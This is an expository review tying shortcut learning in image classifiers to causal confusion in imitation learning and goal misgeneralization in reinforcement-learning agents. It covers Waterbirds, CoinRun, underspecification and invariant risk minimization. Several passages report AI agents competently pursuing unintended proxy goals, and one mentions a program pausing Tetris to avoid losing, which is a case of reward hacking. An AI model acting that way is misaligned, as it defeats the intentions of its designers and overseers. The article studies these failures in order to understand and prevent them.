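# Shortcut learning, causal confusion and proxy goals: the common ground between robustness and alignment

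## Three failures and the claim that they are one

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine-learning system learns a rule that gives the right answers on its training data for a reason that doesn't hold elsewhere. Most research on it comes from work on robustness, the study of how trained systems cope when conditions change, and most of the examples are programs that classify images or text. AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems pursue what their designers want, has a similar-looking problem called goal misgeneralization, in which an agent is trained with a correct reward but still learns to skilfully pursue something else. A third term, causal confusion, is used for a failure in systems that learn by copying an expert.

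Papers throughout the robustness and alignment literatures state or imply that all three failures are instances of one mechanism. If so, experiments on image classifiers are also evidence about the goals of agents, and a fix for one may work on the other. Otherwise, alignment researchers who cite the shortcut literature are relying on little more than an analogy.

### The bird, the brake light and the coin

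*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, a set of images made by placing photographs of birds on new backgrounds. Each bird is a waterbird or a landbird, and each background shows water or land. The two usually match in the 4,795 training images, only 56 of which show a waterbird on land. A network trained in the ordinary way got 97% of test images right on average but only 60% in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, so it was relying at least partly on the background.

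"Ordinary training" here means supervised learning. The learner receives examples, each with the right answer (the label) attached, and adjusts the numbers inside the network, its parameters, until the outputs agree with the labels. The standard recipe is empirical risk minimization, which picks the parameters θ that make the average error on the training data as small as possible:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

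Here $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ its label, $n$ the number of images, and $\ell$ a penalty for getting the label wrong. The formula contains labels but nothing about why a label is right, so a network that goes by the shape of the bird and a network that goes by the water score the same wherever the two agree. It is also an average. Fifty-six images are about 1.2% of the training set, and a rule that misses every one of them still scores well. (The network in fact got these right in training too, presumably by memorising them, and then failed on new ones.)

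*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes the brake-light case. Two networks learn to drive from recordings of a human driver. One sees the windscreen and the dashboard, and the other sees the same picture with the dashboard masked. The dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Both networks predict the driver's actions well on the recordings, but only the one with the masked dashboard drives well on the road, because the other has learned to brake when the light is on. The driving case is an illustration; the paper's experiments used simpler control tasks and Atari games, with the previous action displayed on the screen.

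Training of this sort is called behavioural cloning. It is supervised learning again, with what the expert saw as the input and what the expert did as the label. It produces a policy, a rule that turns observations into actions. The policy fails partly because of timing. A driver who brakes keeps braking for a while, so the light is already on in nearly every recorded frame of braking, and "brake if the light is on" predicts the recordings almost perfectly. But the light is an effect of braking, so when the network drives and nobody else presses the pedal, the light stays off and the car does not stop for the pedestrian.

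A reinforcement learning agent learns from a numerical reward instead of copying correct answers. It acts in an environment, and training shifts its policy towards whatever earned more reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still dodged obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The reward was correct throughout, so this was not reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a mistake in the reward.

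In each case, the situations after training differ from those in training, which is called distribution shift. Experimenters caused the shift in two of the cases, by breaking the link between bird and background and by moving the coin, but the cloned driver causes its own shift by taking over from the human.

The usual test catches none of this. Developers set aside a random part of the data, train the system on the rest, and then test it on the part they set aside, which contains the same correlations. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) gives a toy example. A network learns to tell stars from moons in pictures where stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and moons are always in the other two corners. It does well on set-aside pictures of the same kind but drops to random guessing when the positions vary, because it had learned to tell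 the shapes apart by their position.

### Four steps, and a fifth

As a single mechanism, the claim comes to this:

1. The training data fit more than one rule about equally well.
2. The learner's inductive bias, its tendency to settle on some of the rules that fit rather than others, favours the easier rule, which is not the intended one.
3. Later, the correlation that made the two rules agree breaks.
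4. The system goes on acting on the rule it learned.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) expresses the core of this in terms of empirical risk minimization. Suppose two settings of the parameters, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, give functions that both perform well on the training data but differ on the test data. Inductive bias and chance (the random numbers a network starts from, for example) then determine which one training produces, and if it is the wrong one, the test score may be terrible. The argument is the same whether the inputs are images and the outputs are labels, or the inputs are an agent's observations and the outputs are its actions. This is the best formal reason for thinking that the three failures belong together.

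Any of the steps can fail in a particular case. The first fails when the training data contain enough distinguishing cases, which are examples where the intended rule and the shortcut call for different behaviour, such as a landbird over water or a coin halfway along the level. A small number can be enough. Langosco and colleagues found that randomising the coin's position in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem.

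The second step is the most open to doubt, because "easier" has to mean more than "what the network learned". Geirhos and colleagues attribute ease to the combined effect of the network's architecture, its training data, the error measure and the optimisation procedure. They add that a convolutional network, which responds to a pattern in much the same way wherever it appears, could not have taken the shortcut in the star-and-moon task. How easy a rule is to learn therefore depends on the learner as well as the rule. For agents, Langosco and colleagues suggest that a proxy goal (one that calls for nearly the same behaviour in training and different behaviour elsewhere) may be learned instead of the intended goal because it uses simpler features, or because it is denser, meaning that the agent attains it more often. The explanation from simplicity also applies to classifiers, but density has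 no obvious counterpart there.

Step four matters because a system that gets feedback after training could in principle detect that something is wrong. One agent that Shah and colleagues examined had that chance. Its task was to visit coloured spheres in the correct order, and it had trained alongside a partner that knew the order. When the researchers substituted a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it and kept collecting penalties, even though its observations included its past rewards.

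Goal misgeneralization needs a fifth condition on top of the four: an agent must keep its skills after the shift but use them to pursue the wrong goal. The agent that followed the wrong partner met this condition because it still steered skilfully around obstacles. When the researchers flipped the same agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent, which is a capability failure. Alignment researchers care about the fifth condition because skilled pursuit of the wrong goal can do more damage than incompetence. Doing nothing, or acting at random, would usually have earned this agent a reward of 0 or 1, whereas following the wrong partner took its reward well below zero.

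The fifth condition is harder to state precisely than to illustrate. Langosco and colleagues compare the probability of an agent's path $\tau$ through the new environment under two explanations. $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$ is the path's probability if it was produced by pursuing one of a range of possible rewards, and $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ is its probability under a range of "devices", which are policies with no objective. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the intended reward is low and, on average, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$. They could compute this in a small grid world, but they concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

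Shah and colleagues use a looser test. The system must be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little tuning would make it perform the task well, but its behaviour there must fit a different task. Their definition does not require the system to have an internal representation of a goal, let alone a desire.

### Where the names come from

The observation is much older than the names. In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues used "shortcut learning" as a common term for problems that already had names, including dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect. Hans was a horse that seemed to understand human language but was reading his questioners' faces.

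*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) reported that researchers were still working on the same problem separately, under different terms. It defines a spurious correlation as a link between the right answer and a feature that is not relevant to the task as intended. A shortcut occurs when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. If the task were to sort pictures by habitat, the water would be relevant and the bird spurious. Whether something counts as a shortcut therefore depends on what the designers wanted, and so does whether a goal counts as wrong. This is one similarity between the two fields that can be established without an experiment.

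"Causal confusion" means relying on a correlate or an effect of the expert's action as if it were the cause. The term comes from the title of the 2019 paper by de Haan and colleagues, who mostly write "causal misidentification" in the text.

Alignment researchers reached the idea by a different route. In 2018 Paul Christiano separated benign failures, in which an agent stops behaving capably in a new situation, from malign ones, in which it capably pursues an unintended objective. Evan Hubinger called the second kind "objective robustness failure" in 2020, and the first public version of the coin paper used the same term. Rohin Shah then proposed "goal misgeneralization", which Langosco and colleagues adopted so that readers would not confuse the problem with a badly specified reward. The earlier term shows that alignment researchers treated the problem as one of robustness from early on.

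### How strongly the authors assert the link

Langosco and colleagues cautiously write that goal misgeneralization "can also resemble" what happens when supervised models use unreliable features. They describe both as competent behaviour that works in training and fails outside it, and they cite work on shortcuts and underspecification (the condition in step one) as related. Yet they also argue that goal misgeneralization is a natural category with distinct causes, which does not fit easily with the idea of a single mechanism.

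Shah and colleagues call goal misgeneralization "a specific kind of robustness or generalization failure", a strict subset of the wider problem. They also apply the term to shortcut learning. On their reading, a classifier that separates wolves from huskies by looking for snow has the misgeneralized goal of detecting snow, and it remains capable of detecting image features. This is the strongest version of the claim that the three failures are one, and it comes partly from their broad definition. If any classifier with a shortcut counts as having a goal, the fifth condition no longer excludes much.

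*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) takes a middle position. It treats goal misgeneralization as similar to shortcut learning, but emphasizes shortcut reward functions rather than shortcut policies. In the coin game, "press right" is a shortcut policy, and a reward for being at the end of the level is a shortcut reward function. An agent that behaves as if it had learned that reward function can find new routes to the end of levels it has never met.

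Robustness researchers at first made a weaker case for the connection. Geirhos and colleagues extended the idea of shortcuts to reinforcement learning, but their leading example was a program that paused Tetris to avoid losing. That is reward hacking, where the fault lies in the reward, unlike in the coin case.

Newer work connects the two fields more directly. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) compare shortcuts to the way conspicuous features drive what their maze agents pursue, and they cite both the shortcut and causal-confusion papers. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply the grouping of examples that Sagawa's team had used for birds to language-model agents that learn by reinforcement when to call a tool. One agent called web search on mathematics problems up to 39 percentage points more often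 when they carried a tag that had accompanied factual questions in training. The agent had plainly learned a shortcut, but it is much less clear whether that shortcut amounts to a goal.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment, defines goal misgeneralisation as a model drawing incorrect general lessons from its training data, and gives the coin agent as its example. The waterbird classifier would fit that definition equally well.

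### What each kind of evidence can show

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that standard reinforcement learning permits a policy with the wrong goal when levels that distinguish it from the intended goal are rare enough in training. They note that their result shows only that this can happen, and that they do not model inductive bias. A proof of this kind supports step one but does not settle step two.

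Controlled experiments provide stronger evidence, because a researcher who plants a correlation and then removes it can show that it caused the failure. Similar experiments on classifiers, imitators, agents and learned reward functions can show whether the same steps recur in each. They do not establish how often the failure happens in practice. Shah and colleagues say that many of their own examples were deliberately built to display the failure and so reveal little about how likely it is. Comparing which features different systems come to rely on is especially relevant to step two, because if classifiers and agents with similar networks favour the same features, a common bias becomes plausible.

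Estimating how often these failures occur would require evidence from deployed systems, but their causes are hard to determine there. For example, InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI had tuned to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to be informative from innocuous questions and applied this to harmful ones. But the instructions to the human labellers put helpfulness first during training, so the labellers may have preferred such answers, in which case the model did not misgeneralize.

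A more direct test is whether remedies transfer. If the failures share a mechanism, a treatment developed against shortcuts should also work on proxy goals, and if it clearly doesn't, that is evidence against a shared mechanism. Success is weaker evidence when the treatment is just more varied training data, since that helps with almost any failure of generalization.

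## Theory: why training data do not settle which rule is learned

Training selects a rule by its score on a body of data, so the score cannot decide between rules that tie. Shah and colleagues therefore conclude that when two parameter settings score the same in training but differ on the test, inductive bias and chance determine which one is learned. On its own, this is close to a truism, because it does not establish how common such pairs are or how much of the choice is due to bias rather than chance.

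### Predictors that tie

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) provides some of the best evidence on both points. It calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many predictors that do about equally well on held-out data from the same source.

The simplest example from D'Amour and colleagues is a standard epidemic model, not a neural network. The model has two unknowns: the rate $\beta$ at which an infected person passes on the disease, and the number of days $D$ for which that person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak nearly everybody is still susceptible, so infections grow exponentially at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, and early case counts determine only that difference. For illustration, $\beta = 0.3$ with $D = 10$ and $\beta = 0.45$ with $D = 4$ both give growth of 0.2 a day. The early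 curves are the same, but at the peak about 30% of the population is infected at once in the first case and about 12% in the second. In their simulations, forecasts that fitted the early data identically had peaks orders of magnitude apart. The forecast depended on the value of $D$ from which the fitting procedure happened to start.

Neural networks have far more unknowns. The same team trained 50 copies of an image classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, varying only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and a copy's accuracy on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on pixelated ones.

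A similar experiment measured reliance on one shortcut, the association between gender and profession. The researchers trained the language model BERT from scratch five times, then tuned each version 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. All the tuned models agreed closely with human ratings, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers then tested whether each model rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. The correlation between a model's gender associations and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

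Comparing identically trained networks gives a rough way to tell bias from chance. If the data or the learner strongly favour a shortcut, the networks should all have the same defect, but if they differ, chance partly determined what each one learned. The BERT models seem to show both effects, since they all leaned the same way but by very different amounts.

### Behaviour that fits several rewards

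An agent's goal can be underspecified too. Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out, from an agent's behaviour, which reward it is pursuing. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build on an earlier theorem that gives the exact set of candidates. If an agent follows policy $\pi$ in a known environment, that policy is optimal for every reward $R$ such that

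$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0 \quad \text{for every action } a$$

Here $R$ lists the reward for each state, $P_\pi$ and $P_a$ hold the probabilities of moving between states under the policy and under action $a$, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\gamma$ is the factor by which a reward shrinks with each step of delay. The condition means that the agent could never have done better by choosing a different action. Many different rewards usually satisfy it.

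Some of this ambiguity is harmless. A reward that is the same everywhere makes all behaviour optimal, so no observation can rule it out. Multiplying every reward by a positive number, or adding the same amount to each, does not change what the agent would do in any environment. Amin and Singh set these cases aside as matters of representation. The remaining ambiguity, which they call experimental unidentifiability, arises when two rewards make the same behaviour optimal in the environment at hand but different behaviour optimal in another.

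Their example is an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps a square y is also rewarding, though less so, and the agent passes through it whenever doing so doesn't lengthen its path. The agent would make the same moves in either case. When the experimenter moves the walls so that x is at least 11 steps away and y at most four, the agent goes to y, which rules out the explanation that only x is rewarding. This choice also gives a rough ratio between the two rewards. If each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.8, y must be worth at least $0.8^7 \approx 0.21$ times as much as x.

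Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can freely choose the effects of actions needs only about $\log(d/\varepsilon)$ environments to estimate the rewards of $d$ states to within $\varepsilon$. Observing behavior in a single environment is much less informative. In their tests on 10-by-10 mazes, where the largest reward was 10, the best estimate from any single maze was off by more than 5 for at least one state.

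The same ambiguity arises in the coin game. As long as every coin is at the end of its level, a reward for the coin and a reward for the end of the level make the same behaviour optimal, so developers who watch the agent on those levels can't tell which it is pursuing. The theorem concerns an observer rather than a training process, and it assumes an agent that maximises some reward perfectly, which a trained network may not do. But the ambiguity also affects training, because an agent that plays these levels perfectly earns the maximum under either reward, so training won't correct it if it is pursuing the wrong one.

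### Two features in a table

Exact ties are easy to reason about but somewhat unusual, because in most datasets the shortcut sometimes fails. For example, a task might have two binary features, a core feature that always equals the right answer and a spurious feature that agrees with it in 95% of training examples.

| Rule | Accuracy in training (features agree in 95%) | New examples, features agree in 50% | New examples, features agree in 5% |
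|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the core feature | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Follow the spurious feature | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| Follow the spurious feature and memorise the exceptions | 100% | 50% | 5% |

The shortcut's accuracy equals the rate at which the features agree, so the intended rule is only five points more accurate on the training data. A large network can close that gap by memorising the exceptions, as the waterbird classifier presumably did. Its accuracy would then drop back to 95% on held-out data from the same source, which wouldn't alarm many developers. If the features agreed 99.9% of the time, the gap would be a tenth of a point, about the same as the spread between D'Amour and colleagues' identically trained classifiers.

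### Missing examples and missing variables

The learner's inputs include everything that determines the answer in this table. Only the frequency of each combination of features changes between training and use. Statisticians call this covariate shift: the distribution of inputs $P(X)$ changes, while $P(Y \mid X)$, the probability of each answer given the input, stays the same. Enough training examples on which the candidate rules give different answers will settle which rule is learned. *Learning explanations that are hard to vary* (2020) gives the example that if grass predicts cows in only 80% of the data, then "cow" cannot mean grass.

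The number of cases needed to separate two rules depends on the learner as well as the data. In one of Shah and colleagues' examples, an agent in a small grid world earns reward for apples and loses reward when a monster catches it. Shields protect it but earn nothing. The researchers trained the agent on 25-step episodes, when monsters were almost always around, so "prefer shields" and "prefer shields while there are monsters" called for much the same behaviour. The data could still separate the two rules, because the agent ate some apples and never earned anything for a shield. Yet in 200-step episodes it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone. Training on 100-step episodes, which included stretches without monsters, fixed the problem.

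Now suppose that the answer depends on something the learner can't observe. Robert Kirk and David Krueger, two alignment researchers, gave an example in 2022 about predicting who buys ice cream from who is wearing shorts. Sun makes people do both, so it is a confounder, a variable that influences both the input and the outcome. Say, for illustration, that people in shorts buy ice cream with probability 0.9 when it is sunny and 0.1 when it isn't. If a share $p$ of the days on which people wear shorts are sunny, then

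$$P(\text{ice cream} \mid \text{shorts}) = 0.9p + 0.1(1-p) = 0.1 + 0.8p$$

Where 80% of those days are sunny, a model that observes only the shorts will learn a probability of 0.74. In a place where only 20% are sunny, the correct probability is 0.26. The estimate of 0.74 is correct for the sunnier place, and more examples from there would only make it more precise. This kind of change in $P(Y \mid X)$ itself is called concept shift.

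More varied data don't fix the error either. If half the examples come from each place, the model learns 0.5, which is off by 0.24 in both. For the model to be right in the cloudy place, its training data would need the same share of sunny days as that place has. Alternatively, the model could observe the weather or receive the location of each example as an input.

D'Amour and colleagues similarly distinguish structural failures, where the most accurate predictor on the data has to use the shortcut, from underspecified ones, where a predictor that relies on the right features could score just as well. In one example, doctors had marked suspicious skin lesions with surgical ink, and a classifier trained on the photographs came to rely on the ink. The doctors may have known things that the photographs don't show. If so, the ink carries information about the diagnosis that is nowhere else in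 the image, so the most accurate predictor has to use it and the failure is structural.

The boundary between the two kinds of shift depends on what the learner can observe. If the ice cream model has a column for the weather, the move from the sunny place to the cloudy one becomes ordinary covariate shift, because the 0.9 and the 0.1 hold in both places. This matters for the claim that shortcuts, causal confusion and proxy goals share a mechanism, because all three opening cases involve missing examples rather than missing variables. The bird is in the picture, the coin is on the screen, and the pedestrian is visible through the windscreen. The network with the masked dashboard drove well on that view alone, though researchers dispute how causal the brake-light problem is. An argument about missing variables therefore doesn't explain these failures, even when both are described with the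 word "spurious".

### The argument against relying on scale

Kirk and Krueger used their example to question the popular expectation that larger networks and more data would, with few other changes, produce AI systems that are highly competent and reason with human concepts. They thought the problem was likely to prevent systems from reasoning with human concepts but less likely to prevent them from being competent, so they considered it an alignment problem.

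The argument begins with how developers train large models, mostly by minimising a simple prediction error on a fixed, diverse dataset. Any such dataset lacks some relevant variables, so perfect prediction is impossible, and a model can reduce its error by using correlations like the one between shorts and ice cream. Training will therefore produce models that use them. People will then use these models to make decisions as well as predictions, and the models' actions will lead to situations in which the correlations no longer hold.

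A correlation can help predict an outcome without showing how to change it. Wearing shorts is decent evidence that someone is about to buy ice cream, but handing out shorts is a poor way to sell it, and might even reduce sales because shorts keep people cooler. A system that has learned only the correlation has no basis for distinguishing evidence of a purchase from a cause of one. The result could be a capability failure or, if the confusion extends to the model's representation of its goal, goal misgeneralization.

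Kirk and Krueger list three objections. The first is that the true causal model may also be the one that predicts best, so that large models would find it in practice. They call this speculative but don't dismiss it. The second is that the training data may be so broad that nothing a model meets in use is really new. They doubt this, especially if people want AI to do things that humans can't. The third is that developers may be able to keep tuning a model on fresh data as conditions change. They accept that this may work for prediction but are unsure whether it can keep up with the abrupt change when a model starts to act. They think the most important open question is whether tuning can override correlations that a model learned earlier.

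The premise about missing variables seems the most vulnerable. Text that mentions shorts often also mentions the month, the town or the sunscreen, and these details give a model most of what it needs to infer the weather. An early reply to the argument raised this objection, and the response was that a network can represent a candidate hidden variable, but confirming that it is the right one requires labels for the source of each example or data from experiments. The objection seems stronger for prediction, which requires only clues whose link to the weather is stable, than for action, because clues that help a model predict the weather don't help it change the weather.

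The argument also applies only to learning from fixed data. Developers now also train many language models by reinforcement learning, in which a model acts and receives feedback on the results. This weakens the opening premise but does not guarantee that a model will avoid shortcuts. The tool-calling agents that Yang and colleagues trained this way still learned one. Whether larger models take fewer shortcuts has to be determined by observation rather than theory.

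### Looking for what stays the same

One response to correlations that vary from place to place is to look for the variation during training. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) imagine pictures of cows from two countries. In one country 80% of the cows are on green pasture, and in the other 90%. If the pictures are pooled, green looks like a good sign of a cow. Comparing the two sets shows that the link between cows and green varies, whereas a cow's shape should be equally good evidence in both.

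They call each source an environment. Their method looks for a representation $\Phi$ of the input, meaning a selection or transformation of its features, for which one and the same classifier $w$ is the best possible in every environment:

$$\min_{\Phi, w} \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \ \text{for every } e$$

$R^e$ is the average error in environment $e$. A representation that keeps the green background breaks the constraint, because the best weight on green differs between the countries.

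A numerical example shows the link to causes. Let $X_1$ cause $Y$, and let $Y$ cause $X_2$, much as braking causes the light to come on. The best linear prediction of $Y$ from both variables gives $X_2$ a weight of $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in $Y$ and the noise in $X_2$ has variance 1. This weight is 0.91 in an environment where $\sigma^2$ is 10 and 0.95 in one where it is 20. The best linear prediction from $X_1$ alone gives $X_1$ a weight of exactly 1 in both environments. Requiring the relationship to stay constant across environments therefore selects the cause, even though the effect predicts $Y$ better in the training data.

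The constraint puts one optimisation inside another, which is hard to solve for a neural network. The practical version replaces it with a penalty of strength $\lambda$:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} \left[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1} R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \right\|^2 \right]$$

The penalty is zero when scaling the network's output slightly up or down would not reduce the error in any environment.

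Arjovsky and colleagues tested this on coloured handwritten digits. The network had to classify each digit as below five or not, but the researchers had flipped a random quarter of the labels, so no rule based on shape alone could exceed 75% accuracy. Colour matched the resulting label in 80% of images in one training environment, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test. Ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy on the training environments and 17.1% on the test, while the invariant method reached 70.8% and 66.9%. Colour, unlike shape, carries information about which labels the researchers flipped, so this is a case of a missing variable, and the shortcut is the better rule on the training data.

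The method needs to know which environment each training example came from, but developers often destroy this information by shuffling their data. Splitting the data at random doesn't help, because every part has the same correlations, and splitting on an arbitrary variable can introduce new spurious correlations. For text collected from all over the internet, it isn't obvious what the environments would be. *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) describes ZIN, a later method that learns the division from auxiliary information about each example, but someone still has to supply that information.

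### The ambiguity comes back

Even with the labels, the guarantees are weak. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analyse data in which some features have a fixed relationship to the label and others a relationship that varies by environment. In the linear case, the method finds the right predictor if there are more training environments than dimensions of varying features. With fewer, it relies on the varying features, and there can even be a predictor that uses nothing else and still has a lower training error than the intended one. An image may have thousands of such dimensions, so "more environments than dimensions" is a lot to ask. (Arjovsky and colleagues' own theorem has a similarly demanding requirement, although two environments were enough in their digit experiment.)

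The result for the non-linear case is worse. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that nearly minimises the penalised objective and is almost indistinguishable from the intended one on the training environments. On environments sufficiently far from those, it behaves like a predictor trained in the ordinary way, and its accuracy falls almost to zero where the correlations that vary between environments reverse. The penalised objective rules out some of the bad rules that the ordinary objective allowed, but others still score about as well as the intended one, as with Shah and colleagues' pair of parameter settings.

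The practical version has a separate defect. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) reduce the digit task to two bits, one for shape and one for colour. When shape matches the label in 90% of cases, and colour matches it in 80% of cases in one training environment and 75% in the other, the ideal method relies on shape alone but the practical version does not. When the colour correlation is reversed, so that colour matches the label in only 10% of cases, the practical version has a squared-error loss of 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.18 for the ideal method. Even infinitely many training environments of this sort would not necessarily prevent the failure. Kamath and colleagues also cite experiments in which ordinary training, with modern networks and data augmentation, performed as well as the specialised methods.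 In *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery*, Aubin, Słowik and colleagues (2021), including three of the four researchers who introduced invariant risk minimization, ask how useful such methods are in practice and propose six small problems for testing them.

This remedy also doesn't suit many of the problems it might be applied to. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) points out that when the input contains all the relevant information, any predictor that uses all of it is already invariant, so methods that only promote invariance shouldn't be expected to beat ordinary training. The paper instead proposes evening out the error across environments, which can also help with covariate shift. However, this method can't distinguish an environment the model has learned badly from one that is inherently noisy, and may push the model to do equally badly everywhere.

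Arjovsky and colleagues suggest extending invariance to agents by treating reinforcement learning episodes as environments, so that a policy relies on whatever consistently leads to reward. This would not help in the original coin game, where running to the end led to reward as consistently as running to the coin. An invariance method needs the unwanted correlation to vary at least a little during training, and developers who can arrange that are already supplying some of the distinguishing cases missing from ordinary training.

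## Experiments on image classifiers: backgrounds and textures

Waterbirds, the source of the opening bird example, is a widely used test of whether a classifier relies on a planted correlation.

### How Waterbirds works

Sagawa and colleagues began with a collection of photographs that gives each bird's species and marks which pixels belong to the bird. They counted seabirds (gulls and puffins, for example) and waterfowl (such as mallards and grebes) as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. They then cut out each bird and pasted it onto a picture of the ocean, a lake, a bamboo forest or a broadleaf forest. In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class got a matching background. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, give the number of training images in each of the four groups:

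| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 (73.0%) | 184 (3.8%) |
| Waterbird | 56 (1.2%) | 1,057 (22.0%) |

Each class in the test set is split evenly between the two backgrounds, because the rare groups would otherwise be too small to measure. But when Sagawa and colleagues report average accuracy, they weight each group by its share of the training set. With that weighting, misclassifying 40% of the waterbirds on land lowers the average by less than half a point, so the worst group's 60.0% accuracy has little effect on the 97.3% average. A classifier that used only the background would average 95%.

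Later runs of ordinary training did somewhat better in the worst group. Roder and Schweighofer got 74.9%, with an average of 93.6%. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, also got 74.9%, but with an average of 98.1%. Much of the difference between the averages is probably due to Roder and Schweighofer counting every test image equally, while Kirichenko's team weights the groups as Sagawa's team did.

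Sagawa and colleagues also trained some networks that, unlike the one that scored 60%, couldn't fit every training image. A heavy penalty on large parameters reduced worst-group accuracy on new images to 21.3%, and stopping training early reduced it to 6.7%. Average accuracy was still 95.7% and 93.8%, so the network trained with early stopping behaved almost like the rule that ignores the bird. This suggests that the first network learned something about birds in general from fitting the exceptions, as well as about those 56 pictures.

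Some of the labels also seem to be wrong. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) includes a species list that counts the Eastern Towhee, the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood-Pewee as waterbirds, though none is a seabird or a waterfowl. If all 200 species have about the same number of photographs, roughly 46 of them count as waterbirds, so these three could account for six or seven percentage points of error among waterbirds on land, but not for the rest of the gap.

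### Texture against shape

Texture is less clearly a shortcut than background. The water behind a gull is not part of the gull, but wrinkled grey skin is a feature of elephants, and a network that recognised them by skin alone would do well on most photographs. Relying on texture counts as a shortcut only if the designers wanted the network to recognise objects as people do, largely by shape.

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, set out to determine which of the two cues convolutional networks use. They first removed texture by reducing objects to silhouettes or outlines. The networks did much worse than people on these, but such pictures also look unlike anything in the training data, so the result was ambiguous. The researchers therefore made images in which both cues were present but disagreed. They used style transfer, a technique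 that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to produce 1,280 images such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People and networks assigned each image to one of 16 everyday categories. The score is the share of shape answers among those that matched either cue:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}} + n_{\text{texture}}}$$

People scored 95.9%, and the four networks scored between 17.2% and 42.9%. ResNet-50, the architecture that most of the Waterbirds experiments also use, scored 22.1%.

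Geirhos and colleagues then re-rendered every ImageNet image in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape bias of 81%. The architecture was the same, so the training data must have caused much of the original preference for texture.

Another of their experiments helps explain why networks trained on ordinary ImageNet don't learn to use shape. They tested a network that could only combine evidence from patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to contain the outline of most objects. The correct label was still among its top five predictions for 70% of ordinary images. When they trained and tested it on stylised images, the figure was 10%. Ordinary ImageNet therefore contains relatively few distinguishing cases that would force a network to use whole shapes.

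### Preference and reliance

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) disputes the original paper's conclusion. Its main objection is that a forced choice measures preference (which cue a network follows when two disagree) rather than reliance (how much it depends on each cue to recognise ordinary pictures). A network may follow texture because the conflict images contain more of it. The texture covers the background as well as the object, and often brings colours and pieces of outline with it. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

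Burgert and colleagues instead suppressed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt global shape, they cut each picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6-by-6 grid also broke up local shape, such as the outline of a wheel. They smoothed away texture with a filter that mostly preserves edges, and removed colour by converting pictures to greyscale. The table gives the percentage of their original accuracy that people and three networks kept. CLIP is a network trained to match pictures with captions.

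| Suppressed cue | People | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global shape | 97 | 83 | 94 | 96 |
| Local shape | 76 | 28 | 62 | 76 |
| Texture | 98 | 80 | 87 | 95 |
| Colour | 100 | 92 | 95 | 98 |

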